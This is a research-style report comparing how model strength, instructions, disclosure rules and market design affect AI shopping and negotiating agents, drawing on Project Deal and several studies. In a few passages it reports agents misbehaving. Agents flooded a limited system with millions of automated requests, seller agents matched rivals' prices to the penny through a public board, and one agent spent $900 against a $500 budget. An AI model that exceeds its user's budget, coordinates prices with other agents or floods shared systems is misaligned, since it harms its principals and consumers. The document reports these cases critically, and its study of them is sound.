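Training can also change a model's bargaining skill without changing its size. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on example negotiations by DeepSeek-R1. The models' share of the surplus roughly doubled, though they completed fewer deals. A small model trained to negotiate might therefore outbargain a more capable one without such training.

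### The model or the instructions

Project Deal offers little evidence that good instructions could make up for a weaker model. Some participants told their agents to lowball and haggle hard, while others asked for friendliness. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic adjusted for the asking price, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less either.

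This is weaker evidence than the comparison of models, because people chose their own instructions. Asking a high price is also part of bargaining aggressively, so adjusting for it may remove some of the instruction's intended effect.

In the reruns of Project Swap, the book exchange, Anthropic itself chose the agents' instructions, and the model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. Microsoft's instructions to push for the best outcome had also helped only a little.

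Other experiments show that instructions can matter a lot. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote and refined prompts for negotiating agents, and ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. According to MIT Sloan, the entrants came from more than 40 countries, and the scenarios ranged from simple sales to contracts covering several issues. MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that agents with a warmer manner got better outcomes. This may partly explain why orders to be tough achieved so little in Project Deal. But the competition only tested prompts against each other, so it can't show whether a good prompt makes up for a weaker model.

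Oh and colleagues varied both. Their prompt gives the buyer's agent a formula for scoring a deal and an instruction to keep estimating the seller's cost from the seller's offers. The prompt raised the older models' average score for single products from 1.16 to 1.58. GPT-3.5 scored 1.51 with it, better than any of the older models did with the standard prompt. The newer models gained less. OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter model rose from 1.33 to 1.41, still far below the 1.85 that GPT-5.1 scored without the new prompt.

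Oh and colleagues graded the agents with the same formula they put in the prompt, which gives the method a built-in advantage, but they report the same pattern in deal rates, prices and buyers' profits. They also found that, with the new prompt, more capable models did better, so good instructions may help strong agents at least as much as weak ones.

The experiments may disagree largely because they tested different kinds of instruction. Most people in Project Deal told their agents what attitude to take, such as "negotiate hard", while the AgoraBench prompt gave agents a procedure for working out what the other side would accept. Few ordinary users would think to write such a procedure, but a company that sells shopping agents could write one for all its customers.

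The main problem in Project Swap was that agents lacked facts their principals had never mentioned, and neither a better model nor a better bargaining procedure can supply those facts. In Project Deal, an agent running on Opus bought one participant the same snowboard he already owned.

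## Would better agents lead to an arms race or greater inequality?

The experiments show why buyers and sellers would each want a faster or stronger agent. But nobody in the experiments had to pay for one, so the results can't show that an arms race is under way. Whether weaker agents would increase inequality depends on who ends up with them.

### A race to reply first

An arms race for speed could grow out of first-proposal bias in five steps:

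1. Customers' agents accept an early offer instead of waiting to compare. Bansal and colleagues observed this in Microsoft's simulated market.
2. A business that speeds up its replies takes orders from slower rivals. This is a prediction, though a natural one, since no business in the simulation tried to reply faster.
3. Businesses notice the effect and pay for speed. This is also a prediction.
4. Rivals do the same, so each business gets about as many orders as before but now has the extra cost. Nobody has observed this either.
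5. Businesses put money into speed that they could have spent on lower prices or better service. This too is a prediction.

Suppose two restaurants split 100 orders a day equally and earn $5 on each order, so each makes $250. For $50 a day, either can buy software that replies first and wins 90 of the orders. If only one buys it, that restaurant makes $400 and its rival makes $50. If both buy it, each goes back to 50 orders and makes $200. Cutting prices wouldn't help a slow restaurant much, because many customers' agents would already have paid its rival.

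Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes something close to a speed race. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote background programs that repeated their requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. However, these agents could repeat requests for free, while a business would have to weigh the price of faster replies against the orders they brought in.

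Hiring has a similar problem. Shahidi and colleagues point out that the labor market has become congested because applications are easier to send, and many firms now receive several times as many applications as in earlier years. Each applicant has a reason to send more, even though the extra volume makes every application harder to notice.

A race to reply first would be fairly easy to stop. If customers' agents waited one minute before choosing, a reply after two seconds would have no advantage over one after fifty. Customers would have reason to want this, because waiting lets their agents compare offers. A race for stronger agents would be harder to stop, because whoever stops paying for them first gets a worse price.

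### A race for stronger agents

Project Deal gives a rough idea of what each side gains from an upgrade. With Opus instead of Haiku, a seller got $2.68 more and a buyer paid $2.45 less. If both upgrade, the two effects nearly cancel, and the price rises by only $0.23.

The table uses an assumed upgrade cost of $1 per deal. It shows how the price changes and how much each side gains or loses after paying for any upgrade, compared with when both sides use Haiku.

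| | Buyer keeps Haiku | Buyer pays for Opus |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller keeps Haiku** | Price unchanged; seller $0, buyer $0 | Price −$2.45; seller −$2.45, buyer +$1.45 |
| **Seller pays for Opus** | Price +$2.68; seller +$1.68, buyer −$2.68 | Price +$0.23; seller −$0.77, buyer −$1.23 |

Paying for Opus leaves the seller $1.68 better off whatever the buyer does, and the buyer $1.45 better off whatever the seller does. So both pay, and together they end up $2 worse off than if both had kept Haiku.

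The cost of such a race depends on the fee. If each side paid five cents a deal, they would waste ten cents between them. At $2.45 each, the most a buyer would pay, they would spend $4.90, in a market where the median item sold for $12. Part of that would be profit for the AI developer, but the buyer and seller would still lose it.

The $0.23 figure assumes that an upgrade is worth the same whichever model the other side uses, which may not be true. The estimates also vary with the method. When Anthropic compared only items that Haiku sold in one mixed market and Opus sold in the other, the seller's advantage was $3.64. The table covers only price, so it leaves out any value that better agents create.

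### When a better agent creates value

A better agent can't make a bicycle worth more by haggling over its price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a supply contract in which the total gain does depend on the agents' skill. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. They negotiate both the quantity and the total payment. The buyer knows whether average demand is 80 units or 40, but the seller doesn't. If the order is too small, they miss sales, and if it is too large, some stock goes unsold.

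The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table gives results for models negotiating with copies of themselves, from older baseline models such as GPT-4o-mini to flagships such as GPT-5.2.

| Model tier | Share of best possible surplus | Contracts that lost one side money | Average rounds | Share of surplus after a charge for delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
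| Baseline | 91.0% | 19.2% | 2.75 | 65.4% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 0.6% | 2.93 | 68.0% |
| Flagship | 98.9% | 0.0% | 3.25 | 65.3% |

Upgrading both sides from baseline to flagship models raised the surplus by 7.9 percentage points and eliminated the loss-making contracts, so some of the spending on better agents would create value. But the mid-tier models already achieved most of this improvement. Above that level there was little surplus left to create, and a stronger agent would mainly help its principal take a larger share.

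The flagship models' advantage disappeared when Liang and Xu penalized delay, because those models took more rounds to agree. The penalty was steep, at 10% to 60% of a side's gain for each extra round. Agents can finish a round in seconds, so Liang and Xu treat it as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses from delay. Delay would matter more if a person had to approve every offer.

Liang and Xu also paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, which shows what happens when one side upgrades and when both do. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

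| | GPT-5-mini buyer | GPT-5.2 buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-mini seller** | 41.9% | 52.3% |
| **GPT-5.2 seller** | 35.2% | 37.9% |

Here too, each side gets a larger share by upgrading, whichever model the other side uses. But the buyer gains less if the seller has already upgraded. Upgrading adds 10.4 points to the buyer's share against a GPT-5-mini seller, but only 2.7 against a GPT-5.2 seller. Once the seller had upgraded, a buyer might decide that the stronger model wasn't worth the fee. The race would then end with the seller ahead and only the seller paying for the stronger model.

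A company's flagship model did not always get a good deal. When selling to other companies' flagships, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27.3% of the surplus, while Google's Gemini-3-Pro kept 47.9%. A firm might therefore do better by testing models on its own negotiations than by buying the highest-ranked one.

The agents' instructions also mattered. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose from delay, and the more patient side usually got more. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in buyers' shares that the experiment's main factors explained, and model tier accounted for 8%. Telling an agent to be patient is free, but the other side can do it too. In a real negotiation, the other agent might also doubt a claim of patience, whereas the researchers presented each side's patience as fact.

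Project Deal offers weaker evidence that better agents create value, because the extra deals people made with Opus may have come at the expense of Haiku users. A clearer test would measure whether the whole market completes more worthwhile deals when everyone has a stronger agent. Participants seemed to value the service, since 46% told Anthropic they would pay for an agent like theirs, but that figure doesn't show how much more they would pay for a stronger one.

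### Would poorer people have weaker agents?

Agents could increase inequality because stronger ones usually get better deals and may cost more to use, so richer people would be more likely to have them. Poorer people would then pay a little more for each purchase and get a little less for each sale. If they didn't notice the worse deals, as may have happened in Project Deal, they would have no reason to switch agents.

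Pricing could reinforce this. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped letting subscribers run outside agent tools at a flat rate and began charging by use. A $20 subscriber could run an agent around the clock under the flat rate, but when users are charged by use, an agent that contacts more sellers or bargains for longer costs its user more.

The gap between firms and consumers could be larger than the gap among consumers. A retailer that makes 10,000 sales a month can spread the work of choosing, testing and instructing a good agent over all of them, while a shopper who buys one sofa would have to do that work for a single purchase.

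On the other hand, people already bargain unequally, since some can hire a lawyer or a broker and some are better at haggling. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could reduce such differences by making it easier to search, collect quotes and negotiate. Someone who buys a home once a decade usually faces professionals who do it every day, but an agent could draw on many earlier transactions. It could also do things its user would not otherwise have attempted, such as asking twenty plumbers for a quote.

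Michelle Vaccaro, who led the large negotiation competition, told the Financial Times that powerful models could give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative. But she said differences in bargaining power could grow if the strongest agents go mainly to people with the most resources. Colliander (2026) relays her comments in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, an article for the Swedish business site Realtid.

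A weak agent could save its user money and still leave them further behind someone with a stronger agent. Suppose that without agents, one person would pay $100 for a bicycle and another, a better haggler, would pay $90. If a weak agent gets the first person the bicycle for $95 and a strong agent gets it for the second for $80, both save money, but the difference between their prices grows from $10 to $15. If the weak agent got it for $85 instead, the difference would shrink to $5.

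The outcome also depends on what agents replace. Most shops now charge everyone the same posted price, so a poor negotiator pays no more than a good one. If shops replaced posted prices with bargaining agents, someone with a weak agent could pay more than they do today. In a market where people already haggle, such as used cars, the same agent might save them money.

In Liang and Xu's study, most of the loss-making contracts came from two baseline models that did not reason before answering. As cheap models improve, their users may therefore avoid the worst mistakes, even if richer users still get better prices.

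None of the bargaining experiments measured who can afford which agent. Measuring the effect on inequality would require data on people's incomes, the agents they use, the prices they pay, and the prices similar people pay without an agent.

### Telling both sides everything

One possible remedy is to give both agents the same information. If each knew the other side's limit, a stronger agent would gain less from guessing it. Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models in *Who Should Know What?* and found that sharing information could make a market work much worse.

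In one of their tests, three buyers and three sellers each named a single price at the same time. The market paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded if the bid was at least as high as the asking price. In one version, the agents knew only how the buyers' values for the item ranked and how the sellers' costs ranked. In another, they knew everyone's exact values and costs.

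| Model | Share of possible gains, rankings only | Share of possible gains, exact figures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

When the models knew exactly what the other side would pay or accept, every model asked for more as a seller, and nearly all bid less as a buyer. In the bicycle example, a seller who knows that the buyer would pay $100 might ask for $95, while a buyer who knows that the seller would accept $60 might bid $65. The ask is higher than the bid and they have only one try, so the sale fails and the $40 surplus is lost.

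The effect was different when two agents could talk. In a price negotiation with four messages, disclosing exact figures raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% but made the deals much more lopsided. Their average fairness score was equivalent to a 70–30 split of the surplus without the exact figures and a 94–6 split with them, so disclosure did not protect the side in the weaker position.

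Disclosing exact values helped some agents that were swapping several goods. Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 72.1% of the possible gains when it knew only which goods the other side preferred, and 85.6% when it knew exactly how much the other side valued each one. GPT-6 Sol's share fell from 97.7% to 90.8%. When there were ten kinds of goods, which made good trades harder to find, knowing the exact values helped nine of the ten models.

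Giving the exact values to a mediator may be more promising. Erdogan and colleagues tested a mediator that proposed the swap with the largest total gain, which both agents then had to accept. With full information, this came close to the best possible result. A real marketplace might be less neutral, particularly if its commission rises with the price.

These results concern people's private limits, not the prices and product details that shops publish. Customers' agents need those details to compare offers, but published prices can also help sellers avoid competing. When Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices for competing sellers, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny, even when they couldn't send messages.

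### Rules that suit the task

If one agent served everyone, nobody would have a stronger agent than anyone else. Paliskara and colleagues found that a single agent did better than separate agents in four simulated tasks: sharing a computing budget, merging software changes before a deadline, booking urgent clinic appointments, and placing group orders or bookings. In the computing budget task with Claude Opus 5, separate agents achieved 30% of the best possible result and a single agent achieved 64%.

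People in these tasks had to share something limited, but they weren't buying from one another. A single agent for a buyer and a seller would have a conflict of interest, because any price better for one is worse for the other. The study is more useful as evidence on how to fix problems between separate agents.

Which fixes worked depended on the task. For the computing budget, groups of four and eight did better than a single agent serving everyone once a lead agent was added to rank jobs by value. In group orders, letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

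The problem with group orders resembles first-proposal bias. One person's request had nearly always been sent before another person's agent placed the order, but that agent had often not yet received it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran the orders without that rule. This gives some reason to think that making shopping agents wait for several offers would also help.

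### Human approval and automatic checks

In Project Deal, agents closed deals without approval, but Anthropic doesn't think they should operate that way in the real world. Requiring approval could have stopped agents from buying the duplicate snowboard, or the $900 iPhone that an agent in Zhu and colleagues' study bought on a $500 budget.

Requiring users to approve deals is less likely to catch an ordinary bad price, because they don't see what a stronger agent would have got. Users may also stop reading requests carefully if they get too many, and each pause for approval gives a faster rival a chance to take the deal.

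Software can handle some of the checks. A spending cap outside the agent's control would stop it from exceeding its budget, however persuasive the seller. Liang and Xu recommend automatic profit checks for firms that use weaker models. In most of the loss-making contracts they examined, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from reselling the goods. A program could compare the two figures before the agent signs, if the firm has a reasonable forecast of demand. Such checks prevent losses, but they don't help a weaker agent win a larger share of the surplus.

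### Equal budgets, auctions and duties to the other side

Tomašev and colleagues propose broader market designs in *Virtual Agent Economies*. One would give every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid for scarce resources, so that richer users could not outbid others simply by having more money. They also call for ways to verify agents' identities and hold them accountable, and suggest limiting how easily problems in agent markets can spread to the wider economy. These are proposals, not experimental results.

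Equal budgets alone would probably not prevent unequal outcomes. Every agent in Project Deal had $100 to spend, and the Opus agents still got better prices. An auction could do more if its rules left less room for bargaining skill. For instance, if the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a buyer can do no better than to bid what the item is worth to them. A buyer with a weak agent would then lose little, as long as the agent knew that value. Collecting all bids before a deadline would also remove most of the advantage of replying first.

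Another approach is to limit how hard an agent may push. Colliander, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has talked to law firms about how agents should represent people in negotiations. The company reportedly wants to understand how lawyers pursue a client's interests while still allowing for a reasonable outcome. It has also considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. Other open questions include how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of other agents. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment.

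Some evidence suggests that users would lose little if their agents were considerate. In Project Swap, Anthropic's book exchange, half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to help everyone get a book they liked. Colliander notes that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while upgrading from Haiku to Opus brought a gain six times as large. But people were trading books they had brought to give away, so ruthlessness may help more when more money is at stake.

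Requiring agents to treat the other side reasonably would not by itself make a weak agent competent. Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents may need to be certified, as brokers and advisers are, and tested on whether they have understood their client. A minimum standard could keep out agents that accept loss-making contracts, but users whose agents barely meet it could still get worse prices than users with the best agents.
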